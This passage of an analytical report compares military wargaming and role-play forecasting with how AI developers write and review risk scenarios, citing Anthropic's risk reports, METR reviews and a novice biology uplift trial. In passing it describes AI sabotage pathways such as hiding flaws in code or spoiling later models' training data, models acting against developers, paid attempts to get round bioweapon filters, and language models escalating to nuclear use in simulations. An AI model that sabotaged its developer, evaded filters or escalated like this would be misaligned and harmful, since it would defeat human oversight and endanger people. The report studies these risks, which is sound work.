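To measure how warning time affects Blue's decisions, a designer could recruit 40 teams and toss a coin to decide whether each gets 14 or four days' warning. Some teams will be bolder or more experienced than others, but tossing a coin spreads these differences roughly evenly between the two groups. If the teams with four days' warning attack first much more often than the others, the designer can attribute the difference to warning time with some confidence.

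The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used this logic to study drones. As Cancian and colleagues describe his experiment, he ran a series of games in which the opponent shot down either a drone or a piloted aircraft, and he varied what happened to the pilot. He recorded the players' discussions. His results suggested that governments would find it easier to hold back after losing a drone than after losing a piloted aircraft.

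Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) used a larger set of games, with 580 players, to study how cyber weapons affect a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system. Some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The vulnerable teams showed no rush to fire their missiles early, even though they risked losing control of them, but vulnerability did make teams more willing to delegate or automate the decision to launch. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapon too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

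A designer who watched a single game might easily have missed this pattern or attributed it to one reckless player. But because people decided in teams, the number of independent observations was much smaller than 580. The players also knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder than real ministers, or more willing to follow a textbook. Random assignment only deals with differences between the teams, so it can't correct for a difference between all the teams and a real cabinet.

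Experiments of this kind also need a simple, standardised crisis, since each team has to face the same problem. That leaves less room for the unexpected moves that make a red cell useful. If an officer thinks of mining the harbour, that is a useful finding in an ordinary wargame, but it may be a problem in an experiment because his team can no longer be compared with the rest.

### Games about AI

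Most games about AI have been run for the benefit of the participants, with little attempt to control the conditions. The best documented is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop powerful AI. The designers wrote the scenario, and facilitators guide the play and decide what happens. Players compete against one another, so a company's rival is played by someone who wants to win.

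In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games run over four years. They report that races between players made the situation more dangerous, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to sustain, and that securing AI systems against theft mattered a great deal. They also think the game taught participants how uncertain AI development is.

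These conclusions come from the facilitators' experience rather than from a comparison of different versions. Forty-three plays are more than CSIS ran, but the facilitators did not set out to hold conditions constant, and both the technology and the players' expectations changed a great deal in those four years. The designers also decide what AI can do at each stage, so if it becomes powerful quickly in the game, that is one of their assumptions. The fragile agreements are more informative because the players themselves made and broke them, though people who come to play a game about an AI race may expect to race.

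In RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) exercises on advanced AI, participants play the US president's senior advisers. In one scenario, they have to respond to cyber-attacks that may be the work of AI agents outside anyone's control. RAND's researchers concluded that a government's response depends heavily on finding out who or what is behind the attack. The exercise can show whether officials would ask the right questions and which department they would call. It is much less informative about what such agents would do, because the attack comes mainly from RAND's script rather than from a red cell trying to beat the advisers.

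The US cybersecurity agency CISA had a more practical aim when it brought officials and AI companies together for two exercises in 2024. They practised responding to a security incident involving an AI system, and CISA used what it learned in a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. One play may be enough for that purpose, because a single game can show, for example, that two companies don't know whom to contact.

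Cancian and colleagues argue that no purpose of wargaming is better than another, but that problems arise when someone designs a game for one purpose and uses it for another. *Intelligence Rising* may be a good way to make a minister think about AI races, but a developer who cited its 43 plays as an estimate of how often such races end badly would be misusing it.

### Language models as players

The main obstacle to repeating a game is the amount of people's time it takes. In 2023 the CSIS team saw little prospect of having computers play instead. DeepMind had trained a program, AlphaStar, to play the video game StarCraft II through millions of plays, but a comparable effort for a wargame would have needed a large team of expert programmers. Language models can read an ordinary scenario brief and reply with orders, which removes much of that difficulty and lets a researcher run a thousand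 plays overnight.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models act as the governments of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have done better with the same brief.

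In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared teams of national-security experts with language models simulating such teams. They gave both a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. In those discussions, the simulated experts agreed far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

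That last result matters most to sponsors who want to use models as inexpensive opponents. A sponsor repeats a game with new people to get different ideas. If a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way, running the game a thousand times is more like interviewing the same officer a thousand times. The sponsor would get a very precise estimate of that model's behaviour but few new ideas.

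The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may play different characters better, but they will not necessarily behave more like human governments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three much newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about deception and their opponents' beliefs, yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Payne had no human teams play the same games either, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the models and how much from the way he set up the crises.

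Models could still be useful for more modest jobs. In the invented war, a staff could ask several models for a hundred ways to stop the convoys, and have a human red cell throw out the foolish ones and play the best. An officer would need only a few seconds to reject a bad suggestion, and one good suggestion might reveal the unguarded harbour mouth. The staff could also use models to rerun a game with many combinations of assumptions and find the few worth a day of human play. In either case, the staff would not treat the share of plays that Red won as the probability of losing a war.

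### Does role-play predict real decisions?

All these studies measure what happens inside a game, but Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in New Zealand, tested games against real events. He took conflicts that had already ended, mostly disputes between unions and managers, companies or citizens, and asked people to pick the most likely decision from a list. Some participants used only their judgement. In other groups, students role-played the two sides of the dispute, and their decision counted as the forecast.

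Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, also recruited 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people should act when the result depends on what others do. Across six conflicts, their forecasts were more accurate than unaided judgement but less accurate than the role-plays. *Role Play Works*, an account of the same research, reports that on the five conflicts in which the parties dealt with each other, the experts were right 28 per cent of the time and students using their own judgement 27 per cent. The experts' advantage over the students therefore came almost entirely from the sixth conflict. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students' 27 per cent was no better than chance.

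One objection was that the choice of conflicts had disadvantaged the game theorists. Green therefore added three conflicts of the types they preferred, and *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) gives the results for eight conflicts.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 357 | 32% |
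| Students in role-plays | 105 | 62% |

Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, came close to testing whether experts could match the role-players by thinking as hard about the problem. He asked experts to list similar past conflicts and use them to make their forecasts. They were right 45 per cent of the time, which was better than unaided experts but worse than student role-players. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although the experts he asked had expected it to.

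Acting out a dispute may help because it makes each side respond to the other. A forecaster working alone has to imagine the union's demand, the manager's answer and the union's reaction, and can easily lose track after the second step. Role-players only have to decide what to do next. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who had worked on role-play before Green, advises giving people their roles before they read about the dispute, presumably so they see it from one side from the start. Armstrong reports that in an earlier set of five real situations, role-plays were right in 56 per cent of 143 predictions and unaided experts in 16 per cent of 172.

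Armstrong also commented on Green's first study, in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*. He found some biases in the design but argued that they favoured the game theorists, so the real advantage of role-play was probably larger than it looked. Armstrong is not an independent judge, since he and Green did research together. A replication by sceptics who chose the conflicts themselves would be stronger evidence.

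The small number of conflicts is a more serious weakness. Green had 105 forecasts from role-plays, but they covered only eight conflicts. If every role-play of five conflicts had been right and every role-play of the other three wrong, the score would have been about 62 per cent. A manager facing a ninth dispute would then see all his role-plays agree without knowing whether they were right. Repeating the game makes the result more stable, but it doesn't correct an error in the brief or a mistaken belief that all the players share.

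A war is also very different from a pay dispute. In Green's disputes, two parties disagreed over a fairly clear question, and Armstrong thinks role-play works best when two sides are responding to a large change. A war over Taiwan would involve several governments, secret information and weapons nobody has used in battle. Role-play suits AI risks even less when the harm comes from an accident, or from a model whose behaviour no student can act out with any confidence. It seems better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a company would pay a criminal group that had stolen its model.

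A researcher could use the same test to see whether language models make good opponents, by giving them Green's eight conflicts and checking whether their accuracy is closer to 62 per cent or to chance. The real outcomes may be in the models' training data, however, so it would be safer to use ongoing disputes and record the forecasts before the disputes are resolved.

That test would not measure the hardest part of writing a scenario, which is coming up with the possible decisions. Green's participants chose from a list that included the right answer, written by somebody who knew how each conflict had ended. The staff planning the convoys have no such list. Green's results show that role-play helps people choose among possible decisions, but not that it would have led the staff to think of the harbour mouth.

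## How AI developers write risk scenarios now

Like the staff planning the convoys, AI developers start without a list of the ways an opponent might act. The public rarely sees developers' Model Reports, so outsiders depend on the documents companies choose to publish. A safety framework lists in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests. A risk report covers all of a company's models and safeguards.

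Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main threats much as a defence ministry describes a possible war. For each threat, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out who or what would cause the harm, what AI would contribute, and how large and likely the harm might be.

| | Known chemical or biological weapons | New chemical or biological weapons | Sabotage | Automated research |
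|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Individuals or small groups with modest resources | Moderately resourced teams, perhaps with experts | An AI model with wide access inside a company or government | People or AI systems directing very fast research |
| How it happens | The model gives novices expert knowledge, and they make and use a weapon | The team develops a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Eight pathways, such as hiding flaws in code or spoiling the training data of later models | Sudden technical progress upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems with dangerous goals |
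| What defenders do | Filter the model's answers, vet exempt users, pay hackers to find weaknesses, prevent theft | Watch for growth in the model's abilities | Monitor models, secure systems, check models for dangerous goals | Watch for growth in abilities and for dangerous goals |
| Anthropic's rating of the risk | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Very low but not negligible | Very low |

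These descriptions are less exact than the Pentagon's. The planners of the invented war assumed 14 days' warning, so an analyst could try four days and find that the plan failed. Anthropic's description of the people who might use a known weapon gives no budget or number of members, so an analyst cannot test the effect of halving the budget. The Code's description of the hackers who might steal a model does give both figures.

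Anthropic varies some larger assumptions. It compares models with stronger protections to older models with weaker ones. It also asks how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and behaved as Anthropic does. This question matters because a company can always point out that its model adds little to a danger its competitors have already created.

Anthropic wrote the scenarios itself. For known weapons, it consulted experts, including some from Deloitte Consulting and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This consultation led it to focus on diseases that could cause a pandemic. It set aside radiological and nuclear weapons in the report because lack of access to materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does.

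The report's four threats also leave out large-scale cyber-attacks and mass manipulation, although the Code requires every signatory to include them. Anthropic says it deals with regulatory requirements in separate documents, so it may have scenarios for these threats, but the public cannot compare them with the ones in the table.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described broadly similar attackers in their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 distinguished a novice with some technical training, who might make a known weapon, from an expert, who might develop a new one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, referred to attackers with low to medium resources.

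The three companies have differed more in how they test. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, counted the types of biological evaluation in their published model cards. Benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions that a computer grades, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that only benchmarks allow easy comparison between companies and over time. But a benchmark tests only one piece of a scenario, so a high score on virology questions does not show whether five people in a rented laboratory would complete a project that takes months.

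### One scenario from attacker to release

The scenario about new weapons has led to the hardest decisions. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic imagines a well-funded team that wants to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. The team would normally have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists. The danger is that the model could do the specialist's work instead.

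Anthropic defines a risk tier, CB-2, for this attacker. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could replace the specialist with it and carry the project from design to use. The tier below, CB-1, covers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known weapon.

Anthropic relied mostly on human experts to judge whether the model could replace a specialist. It asked biologists and chemists, from inside and outside the company, to work through possible attacks with the model's help and to score how much the model had added and how feasible the results were. They generally used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. This is closer to the work of a red cell than most red-teaming of models is, because the experts had to plan as an attacker would.

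Their median score for help with biology was 2, which on Anthropic's scale means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The biologists who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on ways to resist engineered diseases. Independent experts judged whether their ideas matched those of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a tabletop exercise but does not mention an opposing team. The company also ran automated tests of the model's ability to predict or design biological sequences, and compared one set of results with those of 57 people.

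Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, misplaced confidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to some biological research abilities that people could use for good or harm. It released the restricted model to the public as Fable 5.1 and offered the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

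Anthropic followed the same steps for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users missed when working outside their own field. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2, applied the same biological restrictions as for Fable 5.1, and released it.

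Both decisions relied mainly on a few experts' opinions about what the model did badly. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card posted on the online forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. The chemistry panel had only three members, so one dissenter makes up a third of it.

The reviewers also suspect that one automated test underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on a sequence-design task, while the model had two hours and $50 worth of text at customer prices. A specialist in this field earns $150 to $250 an hour, and the reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. A well-funded attacker would not stop at $50, so the test seems to represent a user with less money than the one in the scenario.

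### From "significantly help" to "substitute"

In February, the CB-2 threshold was whether AI could "significantly help" moderately resourced attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, a model met the threshold only if it could replace scarce expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

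The new wording could change the answer. Suppose a team already employs a leading specialist, and the model lets it finish in one year instead of three. Most people would call that significant help, but it might not count under the new wording because the model has not taken the place of anyone the team lacked.

The difference soon mattered for one of Anthropic's models. In its June *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The Next Web reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic again accepted that its models might give relevant attackers significant help without reaching the new threshold.

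The new wording is defensible. "Significantly help" is vague, since a good library significantly helps a scientist, and experts can say more clearly whether a model could replace a particular colleague. Anthropic also restricted the biological abilities of Mythos 5 and its successors even though it placed them below the tier.

Still, the change weakens one of the Code's protections. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that developers who define their risk tiers beforehand cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. That is true only if they do not change the definitions later. A defence ministry that lengthened the warning time from four days to 14 while its plan was under review would have to explain the change, even if 14 days was the better estimate.

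### What METR's template leaves to the developer

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a framework that developers can copy. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and marks which passages came from it. METR warns that it does not consider the example state-of-the-art or believe that the example would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

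A model reaches the example cyber tier if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. To make this measurable, METR requires that the model solve, at least half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

Two companies could apply this test and compare their results, which they could hardly do with "poor strategic judgement". But the tier doesn't specify an attacker or a particular target. A developer could adopt it, run the tests and introduce identity checks without asking what the criminal group of five would do to the electricity company. If it did ask, it might notice that the criminals could use an account stolen from a customer who had already passed the check.

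METR also leaves blanks for developers to fill in. For example, it proposes lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and reminds the developer to justify that choice. A company that copied the wording without adding a justification would have a framework that looked complete but contained little of its own thinking.

### Putting numbers on the steps

A quantitative risk model multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attacker gets through every step and by the damage. The group attacking the electricity company must get through five steps.

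Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining access to the model and the same chance of getting round the refusals. With the model's help it then has a 90 per cent chance of finding a flaw, a 90 per cent chance of exploiting it, and a 50 per cent chance of doing its damage in time. Its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 10 per cent.

Without the model, the group would skip the first two steps but might have only a 20 per cent chance of completing each technical step. Its overall chance of success would then be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2 per cent. If ten such groups try in a year, the model raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.2 to 1.

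The result depends a lot on how the group gets access. If a member already has access to a version without refusals, the group can skip the first two steps, and the chance of success rises to about 40 per cent, or four successful attacks a year. A developer that overlooked this route would understate the risk by a factor of four, even if it had measured the model's hacking skill perfectly.

Few published scenarios allow such a calculation. In its February report, Anthropic cites research by GovAI, an AI policy institute, on converting test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk. The company says preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, but that much uncertainty remains. Anthropic does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how far laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from a text.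 For safety reasons, the company also tests related skills instead of the dangerous tasks.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that Anthropic set out its misalignment scenario more formally than its scenarios for weapons and automated research. In the misalignment scenario, a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company can study its own models and offices directly, which it cannot do with a terrorist group.

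### What outside reviewers have seen

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with access to more than the published text. Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts for *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and an unredacted text for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In the 2026 review, METR judged the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

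In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence in the February report, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A laboratory whose staff work three times as fast with AI might upset the balance of power even though it has not automated its research. By September Anthropic was also reporting on this possibility, and said it had seen no lasting doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

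Anthropic also planned changes to the public report in response to the review, and METR (2026) published its assessments of both the original and the expected new version. Readers can therefore see what the reviewer objected to and what the company changed. Audits of Pentagon scenarios rarely allow this because the drafts are secret.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents working inside the companies, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, URIBurner's repost of METR's findings. The assessment covered the risk that those agents would act against their developers' wishes, but not the risk of misuse by outsiders.

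The weapons scenarios have had less outside review. The LessWrong review points out that Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to study other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. External experts helped with the tests, but testing a model is narrower than checking the company's conclusion against all its evidence. The review cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of how an outsider could do that.

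Nobody requested an outside review of the August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some powers over the company, could have requested one but did not. The blogger thezvi (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust should do so at least next time.

Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft. According to The Next Web, the model returned a generally favourable review after 24 minutes, with three criticisms. One was that the company had completely redacted an incident that revealed a lot about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This may be a quick way to find omissions, but the company trained the reviewer, chose its question and decided what to do with the answer.

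### Is there evidence of tailoring?

AI developers have a motive to write mild scenarios, because a high risk rating can delay a product, require expensive safeguards and drive customers to a competitor. CSET says commercial interests might get in the way of caution. But every developer has this motive, including any that write harsh scenarios, so readers cannot use it to tell which documents to distrust.

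Published scenarios have also omitted hard cases. The clearest example involves contractors whom Anthropic pays, through outside firms, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not work on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records the company would have used to spot suspicious conversations.

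Many of the outside firms could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's own scenario. The company admitted in August that its February report had not considered the contractors, and corrected the report's rating from "very low" to "low". When it searched the conversations afterwards, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic had been paying people to attack the filters throughout this period. It offered up to $45,000 for a general method of getting round them, and more than 100 hackers a month took part. The hackers had to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. That is a sensible way to test a filter, but the prize did not cover ways of avoiding the filters altogether, such as an attacker applying for a job. A red cell reviewing the whole plan might have raised that possibility.

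Anthropic probably left out the contractors by mistake. It apparently overlooked them, and it disclosed the gap after noticing it. Nothing suggests that it left them out to protect a release.

The rewording of CB-2 is more suspicious, because the company knew what it was changing. It already had an early Mythos model by April, so it may have known roughly what the old wording would mean for the next model. But it announced the new wording, admitted that Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers, and added safeguards. If it had been trying to hide a dangerous result, it probably wouldn't have published the sentence that outsiders now quote against it.

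An investigator would need the internal drafts and the dates to prove that commercial pressure caused the change. The innocent explanation would be strong if Anthropic's biologists proposed the new definition before anyone had tested Mythos, and weak if the people responsible for the launch proposed it after a worrying result. The public documents do not settle this. The evidence of tailoring is weaker than GAO's evidence against the armed services, which included admissions by the services' own officials.

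Developers have sometimes rated their own models as more dangerous than they had to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its stronger protections as a precaution. In a trial, people with two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon had scored 63 per cent with the model's help and 25 per cent with the internet alone, and every participant had made critical errors. The score with the model was about 2.5 times as high, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for the stronger protections, so the company could have kept the weaker ones.

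OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model and was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

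Such ratings are evidence that developers don't always write mild scenarios, because the safeguards that come with them cost money. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising the model's power. But the more the safeguards cost, the less plausible it is that the warning is only advertising.

### The developers' case for writing their own scenarios

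A developer knows its model better than anyone else can, and it has information that an outsider writing about attackers would want. Anthropic tests versions from different stages of training, including ones without refusals, and sees how people use the finished product. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts in biology.

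This knowledge is most valuable for scenarios about the model itself. A biosecurity expert or a police officer may know more than the developer about how a violent group recruits, raises money and loses its nerve. The case of the contractors also shows that a company can know its model well and still overlook a gap in its own security.

Speed is another reason. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, and Haiku 5.5 in October. The Pentagon took one to two years to produce a Detailed View of a single threat. At that rate, a developer would release several new models before it finished one scenario.

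But attackers change more slowly than models. Anthropic has judged successive releases against the same hypothetical attacker, a novice with a science degree. For less capable models, it relies partly on earlier results. It ran only automated tests for known weapons on Haiku 5.5, because other models were already more capable. The tests have to keep up with the releases, but a description of the attacker can be used for years, which leaves time for someone other than the developer to write or challenge it.

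The strongest argument is secrecy, because a full account of how a group might make a weapon, and where the safeguards would fail, would help that group. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it removes passages from the public version to protect trade secrets and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. All its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete text.

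A document that every full-time employee can read could also be shared with a few vetted outsiders, and METR has already read unredacted reports on sabotage. Anthropic accepts the principle of outside review. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it asked governments to require developers of the most capable models to engage external evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). The need for secrecy justifies withholding the details of a weapons scenario from the public, but not from a biosecurity expert who has a clearance and no stake in the release.

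## Scenario assumptions compared with later wars, trials and AI incidents

A reviewer with a clearance can say whether a scenario looks sensible, but finding out whether its assumptions were right requires comparing what the planners wrote down beforehand with later events or experimental results.

The planners invented the war to test a force, so they would not be wrong merely because nobody ever attacked the small ally. A peacetime exercise could show they were wrong about the landing if the ships needed four days to land a battalion instead of the two they assumed. Their 14 days' warning is harder to check because it depends on how an enemy and several governments behave in a crisis, and similar crises are rare.

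An assumption also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. The assumption that an attacker has five members and €50,000 would be wrong if the attacker turned out to have had 30 members and €1 million, but "modest resources" could describe almost any attacker. Selection is also a problem, because a headquarters that writes a dozen scenarios will occasionally match a real war by luck, and people will remember the one that matched.

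Robert Gates liked to say of American attempts since Vietnam to predict the next war that "our record has been perfect. We have never once gotten it right", a remark Fitzsimmons quotes in his U.S. Army War College monograph. The remark applies to predictions, not to scenarios written as tests. Gates also left out the summer of 1990, when American officers rehearsed the defence of Saudi Arabia against Iraq shortly before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

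### Internal Look and the invasion of Kuwait

For most of the 1980s US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, planned mainly for a Soviet invasion of Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), planners expected several months' warning, which would leave 30 to 60 days for heavily armed troops to arrive by ship. As the Soviet threat faded in late 1989, the commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told his staff to prioritise an Iraqi attack on Saudi Arabia.

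US planners tested their draft plan in July 1990 in a computer exercise called Internal Look. In the scenario, 300,000 Iraqi troops were massing to invade the Arabian Peninsula. The invented messages soon resembled real reports from the region so closely that planners had to stamp them "Exercise Only", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026). Army officers were still briefing the results in Washington a few hours before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August.

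Schwarzkopf later told an Academy of Achievement interviewer that his choice of Iraq was "a lucky guess, maybe". He had looked for the most dangerous army in the region and considered the worst it could do. That is a sensible way to choose a test, but it does not predict where the next war will be. In February 1990 he had told senators that his area had 13 active conflicts, and he could have prepared well for Iraq and then had to fight somewhere else.

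Some critics at the time suspected that Central Command had chosen Iraq as the adversary to justify its existence as the Soviet threat disappeared. The command did have that motive, but the Iraqi threat was also real. The staff of Third Army, which supplied Central Command's ground troops, also used the exercise to ask for more tanks and Patriot air-defence missiles. The Army then sent heavier forces and Patriots to the Gulf. An organisation's interest in a scenario is a good reason to check it, but does not show that the scenario is wrong.

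The planners were right about the enemy and wrong about several things that mattered more to the plan.

| Assumed in the draft plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| The order to deploy comes at least 19 days before the attack | The order came five days after the attack |
| Iraq needs four days to take Kuwait | Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait City on the first day |
| Iraq goes on to the Saudi port of Jubail in another five days | Iraq did not invade Saudi Arabia that summer |
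| The government calls up 200,000 reservists immediately | The call-up came too late to help the first deployments |

The error about warning could have been disastrous. By the planners' figures, Iraqi troops would have reached Jubail on 11 August, nine days after crossing into Kuwait. President Bush approved the deployment on 7 August, five days after the crossing, so the warning time in the scenario's terms was minus five days. American troops would have had four days to get there and prepare a defence, instead of the 28 in the plan. Grant (2015), in *Air Force Magazine*, quotes Schwarzkopf as saying he knew that the Iraqis could overrun the Saudi oil region in a week.

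Army analysts had already simulated the older plan for defending the peninsula in February 1990. They found that American forces were too light and could not arrive in time if they set out only when the fighting began. The July draft nevertheless kept the 19 days. Perhaps the planners saw no alternative, since every heavier force they considered needed more fast transport ships than the country had.

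Iraq stopped at the Saudi border, and the United States gained more than five months to build up its forces. US forces never had to carry out the draft plan under attack, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Schwarzkopf had misjudged Iraq's aims. Just before the invasion, he told the Pentagon's leaders that an attack was imminent but that he expected the Iraqis to stop once they held Kuwait's Rumaila oil field.

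The exercise still gave Central Command a head start, because its staff had just worked through the defence of Saudi Arabia and the forces it would need. It helped less with the details. *Whirlwind War*, a US Army history, notes that the command had no approved plan in August and had not matched all its requirements to specific units. Between 10 and 28 August, the command and the Pentagon exchanged more than 20 messages changing the original deployment order. The planners had trouble with the many small units that a large force depends on, such as water purification companies. Schwarzkopf also had to ask the Air Force's headquarters staff to design an air campaign against Iraq, because he thought little of his own air planners' ideas.

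Less than a year passed between the choice of Iraq as the scenario's enemy and the war, while the Pentagon later needed one to two years to produce the detailed version of a single scenario. In August 1990, a rough plan for a war with Iraq was more useful than a finished plan for a Soviet invasion of Iran.

Central Command's assumptions about its next war with Iraq were more clearly wrong. In planning slides from August 2002, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later published, the command assumed that only 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006. More than 130,000 were there that month. The planners had been far too optimistic about what would follow the defeat of the Iraqi army, and this time there was no months-long pause in the fighting in which to correct the mistake.

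How long an occupation lasts depends partly on the occupied country's politics, which staff officers cannot measure as they can measure a port, but they could have varied the figure. An excursion with 100,000 troops still in Iraq after three years would have raised questions about rotation, equipment and cost before the invasion, even if everyone had thought it unlikely.

### A laboratory test of the novice attacker

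In their scenarios for known biological weapons, AI developers assume that a model could give a novice much of an expert's knowledge. Testing the whole scenario would be unethical, but researchers can test whether a model helps novices do ordinary laboratory work better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

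Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use a language model. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

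The main measure was success in the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter of what it would be without them, or raising it to 2.6 times that level.

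Other results suggested some benefit. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though the difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low success rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight.

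The trial also tested two sets of written forecasts of the success rates for its three central tasks. The designers had assumed one set to decide how many people they needed, and subject experts and practised forecasters had estimated the other in a companion study.

| | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
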